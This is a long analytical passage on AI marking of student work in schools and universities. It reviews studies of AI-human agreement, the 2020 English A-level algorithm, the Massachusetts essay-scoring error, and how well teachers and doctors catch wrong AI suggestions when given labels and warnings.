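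Green himself would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. The two objections are therefore less opposed than they look, and much of the disagreement is about how much discretion marking needs. Marking a spelling test needs almost none, while marking an essay on a poem needs a great deal. Short factual answers fall somewhere in between, and the case for automation is most plausible for them.

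Some American states have already gone further. According to ClassCloud, a vendor's newsletter, a New Jersey official said that machines alone scored about 90 percent of the essays on the state's tests in the previous year. Texas uses a hybrid system that sends an answer to a human scorer when the software's confidence in its score is low. In *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency concluded that the results were accurate, reliable and fair. It found that the software scored the low-confidence answers poorly, and took this as a sign that the system was sending the right ones to human scorers. In England, Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker for regulated qualifications.

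### How closely AI and human marks agree

The company No More Marking probably has the most favourable evidence for automation. It assesses writing by comparative judgement, in which a judge chooses the better of two pieces and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon), by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reports the results after a year of using AI judges. Two human judges agree on which piece is better about 85 percent of the time, and AI judges agree with human judges 82 to 83 percent of the time. On this task, replacing one of the two people with an AI makes little difference to how often the judges agree.

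Christodoulou reviews the biggest disagreements after every assessment and says that most come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* goes further and attributes all the really big disagreements in nearly 200,000 pieces of writing to human error. The company sells this service, and its own staff decided which side had erred. Humans still make 10 percent of the judgements, so that a person sees every piece of writing twice. The company accepts that its AI still struggles with responses unlike those in its training data, and these may include some of the most original ones.

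*AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in four undergraduate classes, in which 271 students wrote 3,080 short answers. For each question, the instructor marked about ten randomly chosen answers by hand and gave them to the language model GPT-4 as examples, together with the criteria for a good answer. GPT-4 marked the rest, about 88 percent of the total. Its marks and comments went into the course's learning platform. Students could ask for a human to regrade any answer; otherwise, GPT-4's mark was in effect final.

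On average, the AI's marks and the instructors' marks reflected how well a student did on other questions about equally well, though the AI did significantly worse than the instructor in two classes and significantly better in one. Students asked for a regrade of only 1.41 percent of answers, and were slightly more likely to ask when a human had done the marking. Heinrich and his colleagues note that students at this university rarely contest grades, so the rate might be higher elsewhere. Because each answer was marked by either a human or the AI, never both, the trials show that the two kinds of marking perform similarly across a class, but they can't show how often a student would have got the same mark from each.

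AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, compared AI and human marking on handwritten midterm exams, in a mix of Arabic and English, from his own computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. Given a single instruction, Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, divided 60 papers among ten copies of its model and finished in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi marked 20 of the same papers himself. His marks and the AI's had a correlation of 0.97 and an average gap of 0.85 marks out of 20. When the AI marked 15 papers again a week later, its scores barely changed.

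That is impressive for handwriting in two languages, but the study is small and the lecturer was the only human marker, so we can't tell whether another lecturer would have disagreed with him more or less than the AI did. The AI was clearly weaker on drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for keywords when the student hadn't shown an understanding of the concept. AlGhamdi concludes that the AI can assist with objective and short questions but should not replace the instructor on drawings or at grade boundaries.

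AI marking has done worse on long essays. *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that researchers found AI tools typically give higher average marks than humans do. The researchers concluded that these tools cannot be relied on to show how well a student has done.

A project led by the University of Cambridge reached a similar conclusion about reliability. It tested recent versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on 761 essays by psychology students, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, the project's own summary, reports that the AI put between 35 and 63 percent of essays in the same degree band (a range of marks, such as a first or an upper second) as the human marker, depending on the university. Agreement was highest at Cambridge and lowest at Manchester Metropolitan, so good results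 at one university would be a poor reason for another to trust the same tool.

### What an average leaves out

The Cambridge project also found that AI marked the strongest essays too low and the weakest too high. Summary measures of agreement may not show this error at all. Suppose human markers give three essays 50, 60 and 70, and a tool gives them 54, 60 and 66. Both sets of marks average 60 and correlate perfectly, but the best essay no longer earns a first, which usually requires 70 in British universities.

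Only the student with the 66 has a reason to appeal. In the political science trials, nobody asked for a regrade because a mark was too high. Appeals therefore correct only marks that are too low. If the tool is generous on average, as several of these studies found, most of its errors will never be appealed. In AlGhamdi's sample, the AI's marks were 0.68 higher than his on average. Since the average gap, whether above or below his mark, was 0.85, about nine-tenths of the total error was in the students' favour. Generous errors matter when students compete for a scholarship, or when a student moves on to a course she is not ready for.

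A tool's mistakes are also more consistent than a person's. A teacher who gets harsher before lunch affects only the students whose work is marked then. The Cambridge project found that AI marks depended too much on features such as length and range of vocabulary. A student who writes short, plain essays might lose a few marks every time, in every course that uses the tool, but never enough on one essay to think of appealing. But a repeated error is also easier to find in a large sample and to correct for everyone at once.

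Supporters of automation could answer that people should mark the doubtful cases and leave the rest to the machine, as Texas does. This can work, but it may use up much of the time saved. AlGhamdi's review of earlier research describes a study by Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica at ETH Zürich, in which GPT-5 marked a calculus exam for 342 students and a filter passed uncertain answers to people. With a strict filter, the AI's marks matched those of the teaching assistants much more closely, but people still had to mark about 70 percent of the items.

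### England's exam grades in 2020

In the summer of 2020, England went much further than automatic essay marking and used a statistical model to determine A-level grades, which decide most university places. The pandemic had closed schools, and the government had cancelled the exams. Ofqual asked schools to submit the grade each student would most likely have got and to rank the students in each subject. It then used the model to standardise the grades, because it expected teachers to be generous. The model was not AI in the sense Ofqual now uses, but its output became the official result without anyone first reviewing each student's grade.

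For a large class, the model began with the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them for this year's students' earlier exam results to predict a spread of grades, then assigned those grades in rank order. If the prediction included one fail, the student at the bottom of the ranking failed, even if her teacher had expected her to pass comfortably. Teachers' proposed grades carried full weight only in very small classes, which were more common in private schools.

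When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1 percent of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Around 3.5 percent were lower by two grades or more, and about 2 percent were higher. Students protested in the streets. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, and each student received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

Teachers had been generous overall, so a lowered grade was not always wrong. After the reversal, nearly two-fifths of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about a quarter in 2019. The model may have got the national distribution roughly right while giving many individuals a grade they would not have earned in an exam, but nobody can say how many because the exams never took place.

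Appeals could not have fixed this. They deal with one case at a time and work best when most results are right, but here about 280,000 grades had gone down, and universities were filling their places within days. The grounds for appeal were also unclear, because students had no exam script to point to. At first, a school could appeal only for a few reasons, such as an error in the data or a past record that did not represent that year's students. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them the same day.

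A review before publication might have caught some of the worst cases, such as an excellent student at a school with a weak record. But the obvious reviewers, the teachers who had proposed the grades, would not have been neutral, because many would have wanted their own grades restored. The main safeguard missing was an independent check of how the model treated unusual students and schools, done early enough to change the model. Such a check is closer to Green's remedy than to an approval step or an appeal.

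### The Massachusetts essays in 2025

Massachusetts had a much smaller failure in 2025. The state uses AI to score essays in its school tests, the MCAS, with human-scored essays as examples. The AI mis-scored about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue and said it affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts would be nearly ten per district, so one of these figures must be wrong or count something different.

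In mid-July, a third-grade teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some of her students' scores did not fit their essays, ClassCloud reports. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reviewed three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The AI had given the third essay a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. At that age, an essay earns up to four points for developing its ideas and three for standard English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, so a zero meant that the child had earned no points for either. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the department said that the problem was resolved in early August.

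The department already had humans score 10 percent of the essays as a check on the AI. If that sample was spread evenly, its roughly 75,000 essays would have included about 140 of the faulty scores. Human scorers and the AI must disagree about many more essays than that for ordinary reasons, so 140 would be easy to miss. Such a sample can show whether the AI is too harsh overall, but it is much less useful for catching an error in a particular child's score, because there is a 90 percent chance that the child's essay isn't in it. Crocker-Roberge said the proportion of essays scored by humans may not yet be high enough for high-stakes results.

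This case is encouraging for supporters of automation, because the state corrected the error before families would normally get their full score reports in the autumn. But the error came to light because Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems, not through an ordinary appeal. A professional who knew the children and could see both the essays and the scores noticed the discrepancy. Few third-graders, who are eight or nine years old, would dispute a zero, though their parents might if they could see the essay and had some idea of what a six looked like.

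Even a successful appeal can come too late. In Texas, a human rescores an exam when a district asks for a review. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that more than a third of the exams Dallas submitted came back with higher scores in the summer of 2025. A district would naturally submit the results that looked most doubtful, so this share is not the scoring system's overall error rate. The new scores arrived weeks after the school year ended, and in the meantime some students believed that they had failed and might have to take a remedial class.

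## Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

The teacher in Lowell noticed the Massachusetts scoring error because some of her students' scores plainly did not fit their essays. Most wrong suggestions are harder to spot, and how much it matters how often reviewers catch them depends on what one thinks makes a tool advisory. If a teacher misses a wrong mark, she has still made the decision on the approval view, though badly, while on the influence view the tool made it. Someone who cares most about independent judgement would ask why she missed it, since she may not have had time to read the essay.

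### When review improves on the tool

Take a task with only two possible answers, such as whether an essay meets one line of a rubric. Let *p* be the share of the tool's answers that are right. Let *u* be the reviewer's under-reliance, the share of right answers she rejects, and *o* her over-reliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts. After her review, the correct answers are the right ones she kept plus the wrong ones she rejected:

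$$\text{accuracy after review} = p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o)$$

Suppose the tool is right 88 percent of the time, and the reviewer rejects 10 percent of its right answers and accepts 66 percent of its wrong ones:

$$0.88 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.34 = 0.792 + 0.041 = 0.833$$

The tool gets 120 of 1,000 answers wrong. The reviewer corrects about 41 of these mistakes but adds 88 of her own, so accuracy falls from 88 to 83 percent.

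Review helps only if the accuracy afterwards is higher than *p*. Multiplying out the first term of the formula gives *p* − *pu* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) > *p*, and taking *p* from both sides leaves:

$$(1-p)(1-o) > pu$$

In other words, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces. The same condition can also be written as a ratio:

$$\frac{1-o}{u} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is how many times more likely she is to reject a wrong answer than a right one. If the tool is right 88 percent of the time, this ratio must exceed 7.3 for her review to make the answers more accurate, and in the example it is 3.4. If the tool is right 95 percent of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its answers.

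The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some are often worse than others. If the tool looks for cheating, the 41 corrections might all be innocent students it had wrongly flagged, and the 88 new mistakes might be cheaters the reviewer let off, a result many universities would accept.

The formula also slightly overestimates how well reviewers do when they give marks on a scale. Rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves only the right answer, but a teacher who rejects a mark of 14 still has to work out what the essay deserves.

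Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a pattern that fits this arithmetic in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used older AI. Researchers have since run studies with language models and with people who teach.

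### Doubting a tool that is usually right

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and gives credit for effort, so "good job" would not count. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers beforehand.

Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four arrangements with a verdict from the language model GPT-4. The verdict came alone, with written reasons, with highlighted passages, or with both. GPT-4 had scored 88 percent in the researchers' own tests, but they chose items for the study on which it was right 80 percent of the time. This table compares the results without AI and with the verdict alone.

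| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Non-tutors, no AI | Non-tutors, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |
| Wrong where the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |

The formula reproduces these results. For tutors who saw only the verdict, it gives 0.8 × 0.794 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.703, the accuracy the researchers observed.

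Across all the arrangements, people with AI did significantly better than people without it. But no group reached the AI's own 80 percent in any arrangement. The best result was 77 percent, from non-tutors who saw both kinds of explanation.

The tutors' 66 percent over-reliance rate overstates the effect of the AI's wrong verdicts, because the tutors got 52 percent of the same items wrong without any AI. The wrong verdicts added about 14 percentage points. A school that measures only how often teachers accept wrong marks would blame the tool for some mistakes the teachers would have made without it.

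The tutors rejected more of the AI's verdicts than the non-tutors did, both correct and wrong. Neither group was good at telling them apart. Tutors were 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a correct one, and non-tutors were 1.8 times as likely. To improve on a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, a reviewer needs to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a correct one. The non-tutors scored higher mainly because they agreed more often with a tool that was usually right.

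The tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors when working alone, so they had little expertise to contribute on this task. The result therefore doesn't show that expertise is useless. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22. An English teacher with twenty years of marking experience might do better on essays, but that would need testing.

Written explanations made tutors accept more of the right verdicts and more of the wrong ones, with no significant effect on accuracy. Tutors also spent longer on each response, 10 to 12 seconds with an explanation compared with about 6 seconds with the verdict alone.

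The same tutors might be more useful if they saw only the cases where the tool was unsure. Suppose the tool was right on 60 percent of those. For review to help, the tutors would need to be only 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one, a threshold they would barely meet. Texas applies this idea by sending low-confidence answers to human scorers. The approach assumes that people judge doubtful cases as well as they judge the rest, which is optimistic because cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for people.

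Scepticism worked much better in an experiment where the tool was usually wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with 43 percent if they had accepted every figure.

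About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones were more accurate. They rejected more correct figures than the others, but they also accepted fewer wrong ones, which mattered more because the tool was so poor. Chen's tutors were also more willing than the non-tutors to overrule the AI, but this lowered their accuracy because their tool was right four times out of five. A school therefore can't tell whether sceptical reviewers would help until it knows how accurate its tool is.

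### Mistakes that are hard to see

In Beck's experiment, how often people caught a mistake depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the wrong figures that required applying a rule from the instructions to detect. Only 21 percent of participants accepted a suggestion that was correct for a technical reason few people knew.

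Grading tools make both obvious and subtle mistakes. If a tool gives a score out of 20 on a 10-point assessment, the teacher can see the mistake without reading the student's work. But if it gives a 14 to an essay that misreads a poem, she has to know the poem, read the essay and apply the rubric before she can see anything wrong with the score.

Most of the mistakes teachers reported in the Washington classroom pilot were ones a teacher could spot quickly. Tian and colleagues quote teachers who saw the AI deduct points for things not in the rubric or apply standards beyond their students' level. Of the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 18 percent called the feedback incorrect or misleading, after weighting for teachers who reported on several classes. But the pilot did not plant wrong grades or have a second person mark the work, so we can't tell how many mistakes the teachers missed.

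Teaching assistants at the University of Michigan described the same difficulty. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested the tool FeedbackWriter with 354 students in an introductory economics course. For each of about 35 rubric items, the language model GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in an essay, labelled the item "satisfied" or "missing", and drafted a comment. The teaching assistant could change the label, and students saw only the comments that the teaching assistant added to the feedback.

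In interviews, the assistants said that the AI tended to be strict and that they preferred this. When it marks an item as missing, the assistant looks for it in the essay and may find it, but she has little reason to look when it wrongly marks an item as satisfied. In that case, one assistant said, "I might skip over something." A lenient grading tool would lead to more of these errors of omission than a strict one. The researchers did not measure how often they happened, so this is only the assistants' impression, but it is plausible. It is worrying because AI markers have often been more generous than human ones.

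Reviewers also make fewer corrections when correcting takes more effort. In Beck's experiment, half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type made fewer corrections, but they also rejected fewer figures that were right, so their accuracy did not suffer. They were 68 percent accurate, against 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

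On a grading screen, approving a mark usually takes one click, while changing it means choosing a new mark and perhaps rewriting the comment. The extra work may stop reviewers from needlessly changing some correct marks when the tool is good, but it would also discourage them from fixing mistakes when the tool is bad. Paying people to be careful made no clear difference in Beck's experiment, although the bonus was only 75 pence and went to the top tenth of participants.

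### Approval rates

FeedbackWriter's logs show that the assistants kept 88.7 percent of the AI's judgements and changed 11.3 percent. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI was mostly right and that the assistants did not accept its judgements blindly. Both may be true, but the assistants saw the AI's answer before recording their own, so their agreement is weak evidence that the AI was right.

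In a separate check, an outside expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 of the essays on every rubric item and agreed with the AI 84.6 percent of the time. If the expert was right and these essays were typical, about 15 percent of the AI's judgements were wrong, but the assistants changed only 11 percent. Even if every change corrected a mistake, roughly a quarter of the mistakes would have remained. The true share could be higher, because some changes were probably wrong. It could also be lower, because the assistants knew the course and may have had good reasons to disagree with the expert.

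Assistants also changed far fewer judgements per essay on the first drafts of the second assignment (0.7) than on those of the first (4.7). Lu and colleagues attribute this to clearer rubrics, which seems plausible. The researchers had swapped the groups between assignments, so different assistants used the AI each time, and the fall can't be due to the same people getting used to it. Part of it might still be due to the second group checking less carefully.

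In the trial's main result, students whose assistants used the AI raised their scores from 47 to 69 percent between drafts, while the other students went from 50 to 67 percent. But the researchers scored the drafts with the same AI process that had produced the suggestions, so students who followed the suggestions would naturally score well. On a later test, which people graded without knowing which students had received AI-assisted feedback, the two groups did about equally well. The assistants spent about as long on the essays with the AI as without it, although some said it made them faster.

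Assistants who used the AI also gave more consistent scores than those who didn't. This consistency is weaker evidence of good marking than usual, because the assistants saw the same suggestions before scoring, and two who accept the same wrong suggestion will agree with each other.

Agilix Labs reports that teachers using its BusyBee software approved 48 percent of suggested grades without edits at launch and 63 percent twelve months later, across 3 million submissions. The company attributes the increase to growing trust, but it could also come from teachers who had stopped checking the grades.

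Suppose that at launch, 50 of every 100 grades the software suggested were right, and teachers approved 48 unedited, of which 3 were wrong. A year later, they approved 63. If the software had improved so that 68 suggestions were right, and teachers approved 61 of those and 2 wrong ones, their greater trust would be well earned. But if the software hadn't improved at all, the 63 could be made up of 45 right grades and 18 wrong ones.

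These numbers are invented because Agilix has published nothing on whether the approved grades were right. The 3 million submissions make the approval rate precise but don't help separate the two explanations. The rate may also have a more innocent cause, such as teachers who disliked the software no longer using it, or newer assignments being easier to grade. Nor does the figure distinguish correcting a badly wrong score from adding a student's name to a comment.

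The company could test whether deference explains the rise by having experienced teachers grade a random sample of the approved submissions without seeing the AI's suggestions. If the approved grades matched the teachers' grades at least as well as they had a year earlier, deference would be a poor explanation.

A large experiment on this question may already be complete. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a trial planned for 1,500 school teachers. The teachers would grade short examples of student work with no AI, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade plus the context and a one-sentence reason. For some examples, the researchers would vary whether the suggestion was right, so they could measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no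 results. The survey was planned to take about nine minutes, so even good results would show little about how well teachers catch wrong suggestions after hours of grading.

### Doctors under pressure

Studies of doctors have done more to test experienced professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first without help and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten seconds.

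With the AI, the professionals' estimates were more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the practical question is often whether tumour cells make up at least 25 percent of the sample, the minimum for a common form of genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the professional moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments and turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 38.

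Similarly, a tool might bring most essay marks a little closer to what experienced markers would give, yet push several students from just above the pass mark to just below it.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7 percent. That is a share of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the tutors' 66 percent. It may also overstate the AI's effect somewhat, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers. No group in the study repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many right answers would have become wrong anyway.

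There were 19 of these harmful switches with the ten-second limit and 19 without it. But with the limit, the estimates in those cases were further from the truth, by 28 points on average instead of 19. Across all the images, the professionals gave the AI's figure more weight under the limit, almost as much as their own earlier estimate. Those with more experience relied on the AI's figure less.

These numbers are small, and working against a countdown is different from marking 120 essays. Still, the result suggests that a school could miss the effect of a heavy workload if it counted how often teachers accepted wrong marks without also checking how wrong those marks were.

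Unlike essay markers, doctors often find out later whether the advice was right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether this feedback helps doctors catch wrong advice. In two experiments with 105 and 118 doctors, each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented drug for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

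The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whichever label they had. The doctors still gave it to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56 percent of the others, and afterwards rated it as clearly more effective for the first group. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors should have rated its effectiveness at 0 out of 100, but they rated it at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

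It was reasonable to trust the label at first, since the doctors knew nothing else about the patients, but following it affected what they could learn. In the second experiment, an average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover, leaving only about 7 untreated for comparison. Among the "less sensitive" patients, the doctor treated 11 and saw about 8 recover. The label seemed right because the doctor had treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients and so saw more of them recover. Real doctors can consult medical histories and other doctors, and Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to hospitals.

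A university that uses an at-risk list could make the same mistake. If tutors phone only the students on the list, and most of those students stay, the tutors will probably conclude that the list picks the right students and that the calls work. They would be more likely to notice a bad list if they also phoned a random selection of the other students and compared dropout rates with and without a call.

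## Whether labels and warnings change reliance

A supplier can add a label such as "AI-generated" or "may contain errors" to a grading screen at almost no cost, to help teachers catch the AI's mistakes they would otherwise miss. Whether the label changes what a teacher does depends partly on what kind of label it is.

| Kind of label | Example beside a mark of 14 | What it is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
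| Origin | "AI-generated" | Let the teacher know that a machine produced the mark, so that she looks for the mistakes machines make |
| Status | "Draft, review before use" | Make clear that nobody has decided the mark yet and that she has to |
| Quality | "Agrees with human markers 85% of the time" or "low confidence" | Help her decide how closely to check the mark, or whether to use the tool at all |
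| Warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Make her more suspicious of all the tool's marks |

Origin and status are easy to confuse because products often combine them, as in "AI-generated draft". A grade that the software has already posted is AI-generated but no longer a draft, while a teaching assistant's provisional mark is a draft that no AI produced.

A label also has to do more than make teachers cautious, because a teacher who distrusts every mark may change correct ones. Suppose 12 of a tool's 100 marks are wrong. An "AI can make mistakes" warning beside every mark helps only if it prompts her to read the essays and she can recognise a wrong mark. If the tool instead labelled 30 marks "low confidence", including 9 of the 12 wrong ones, she would know which to check first. But she might check the other 70 less carefully, and three of those would still be wrong.

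### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In the most relevant experiment on origin labels, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece one piece of student work each, matched to their subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. They told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

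The work had five parts, and a list beside it showed which were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher then gave the mark she thought the work deserved.

The researchers measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark, which they call the grading fairness gap:

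$$\text{grading fairness gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|$$

If a teacher raises the harsh 5 to 6.5, her gap is |6.5 − 8| = 1.5. If she leaves it at 5, her gap is 3.

When the 5 was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 for teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark and 1.59 for those who thought an AI had. The difference is 0.20, or about 14 percent. After adjusting for things like the teachers' age, experience and county, Goulas and his co-authors estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30, or 22 percent of 1.39.

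When the 5 was too lenient, the average gap was about 1.9 with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI label could still have widened the gap by as much as it did for harsh marks, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

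The AI label also accounted for a fairly small part of the error, so a school that hid it would still have most of that error. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the 5, and had a list of the right and wrong parts in front of them, they corrected only a little over half of the three-point error if it was harsh and about a third if it was lenient. Some of the remaining error is probably anchoring on the 5. But no group marked the work without seeing a 5 first, so some of it may just reflect how teachers mark, such as a reluctance to give anyone a 2.

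No group saw the 5 without a source, so the AI label may have made teachers more deferential, or the colleague label may have made them more willing to disagree. Teachers know that some colleagues mark harshly, and may feel free to overrule them.

### Whether strictness looks like competence

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), is that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence". After marking, the teachers rated the colleague or AI on ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and how well they understood its reasons. Perceived ability accounted for about 73 percent of the AI label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47 percent. The researchers estimated these shares separately, so they overlap and can't be added.

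This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The teachers gave their ratings after their marks, so a teacher who had left the 5 alone may have justified her choice by rating the grader as able. The ratings also don't fit the explanation well. Teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks, though the gap was smaller for harsh marks. So they don't seem to have thought the strict AI was better than a strict colleague. At most, a harsh mark lowered their opinion of the AI less than their opinion of the colleague.

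The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Among the other teachers it was close to zero. Monash Business School presents this as one of the study's most striking findings, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

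The teachers were, on average, unenthusiastic about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for whether it was ethically acceptable. Yet the AI label made them correct harsh marks less. A supplier therefore can't assume that the label "AI-generated" will make a sceptical teacher more cautious.

The experiment was also very different from ordinary marking. Each teacher judged one made-up case in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and no real student got the mark. The reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. All the teachers worked in Greece, and they were older and more highly qualified than Greek teachers in general. The researchers deliberately made the fair mark unusually easy to work out by listing the right and wrong parts, so that they could separate reluctance to overrule the AI from difficulty in spotting the mistake.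 With a real essay, uncertainty might make a teacher rely on the AI more, or trust her own reading instead.

### Why teaching assistants preferred a strict AI

The Michigan teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter told Lu and colleagues that overly strict AI judgements were easier to correct than lenient ones would have been. This seems to be the opposite of the Greek teachers' experience, as they were worse at correcting a harsh mark when it came from an AI.

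The two results are less contradictory than they look because the study with assistants compared a strict AI with a lenient one, while Goulas and his co-authors compared a strict AI with an equally strict colleague. If we compare the strict and lenient AI in the Greek figures, teachers ended up closer to the fair mark with the strict one (an average gap of about 1.6) than with the lenient one (1.8). That agrees with the result for the assistants, though the difference is small and could have more to do with teachers' dislike of giving a 2.

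The assistants also did a different task, checking verdicts on single rubric items. The Greek teachers saw a 5 for the whole piece, which is less specific, and correcting it meant disagreeing with an overall judgement. The assistants had also used their tool for weeks and learned that it was usually too strict, whereas the teachers saw only one mark and knew nothing about how the AI usually marked.

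The assistants said in interviews that they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's verdict. That would have given them a judgment to compare it with, but people may describe their work as more careful than it was. The Greek experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a harsh mark from an AI because it recorded what teachers did, although the situation was artificial.

### Warnings that AI can be wrong

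Warnings have done better in experiments than the origin label. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to play doctors and diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. A sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive in one version of the task and negative in the other. Participants saw an AI's suggestion alongside the picture for 60 samples, then classified 25 more without the AI.

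The biased AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one type, in which the two colours were split 60 to 40 in a particular direction. This type made up 10 of the first 60 samples. The researchers wanted to know how often people would copy the mistake, and whether they would keep making it after the AI was removed.

In the first experiment, one group of students learned that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 percent were correct, and a third got no figure. In the second, half the participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across its two versions.

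| What participants learned about the AI | Wrong with the AI | Wrong afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |

The general warning cut these errors by nearly half, a significant difference between the groups. It also seems to have done little harm, because people who had read it did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right.

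The first experiment's results are less clear. The averages support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy, but the two groups given a figure did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the "20 percent wrong" group and the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the trials with the AI. People given no figure made more errors as they went on, while the group that knew about the AI's errors stayed cautious.

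People who were shown no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22 percent on average, close to the true rate of 17 percent. They had apparently noticed that the AI made mistakes, but they still copied more of them than the other groups did. In a third experiment, the warning gave only partial protection, since people who read it before using the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

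These tasks suited a warning unusually well because anyone who looked carefully at the picture could see which colour was more common. People needed only a little extra suspicion to catch the mistake. A wrong essay mark is rarely that easy to spot, so a teacher may heed the warning, reread the essay and still think 14 is right.

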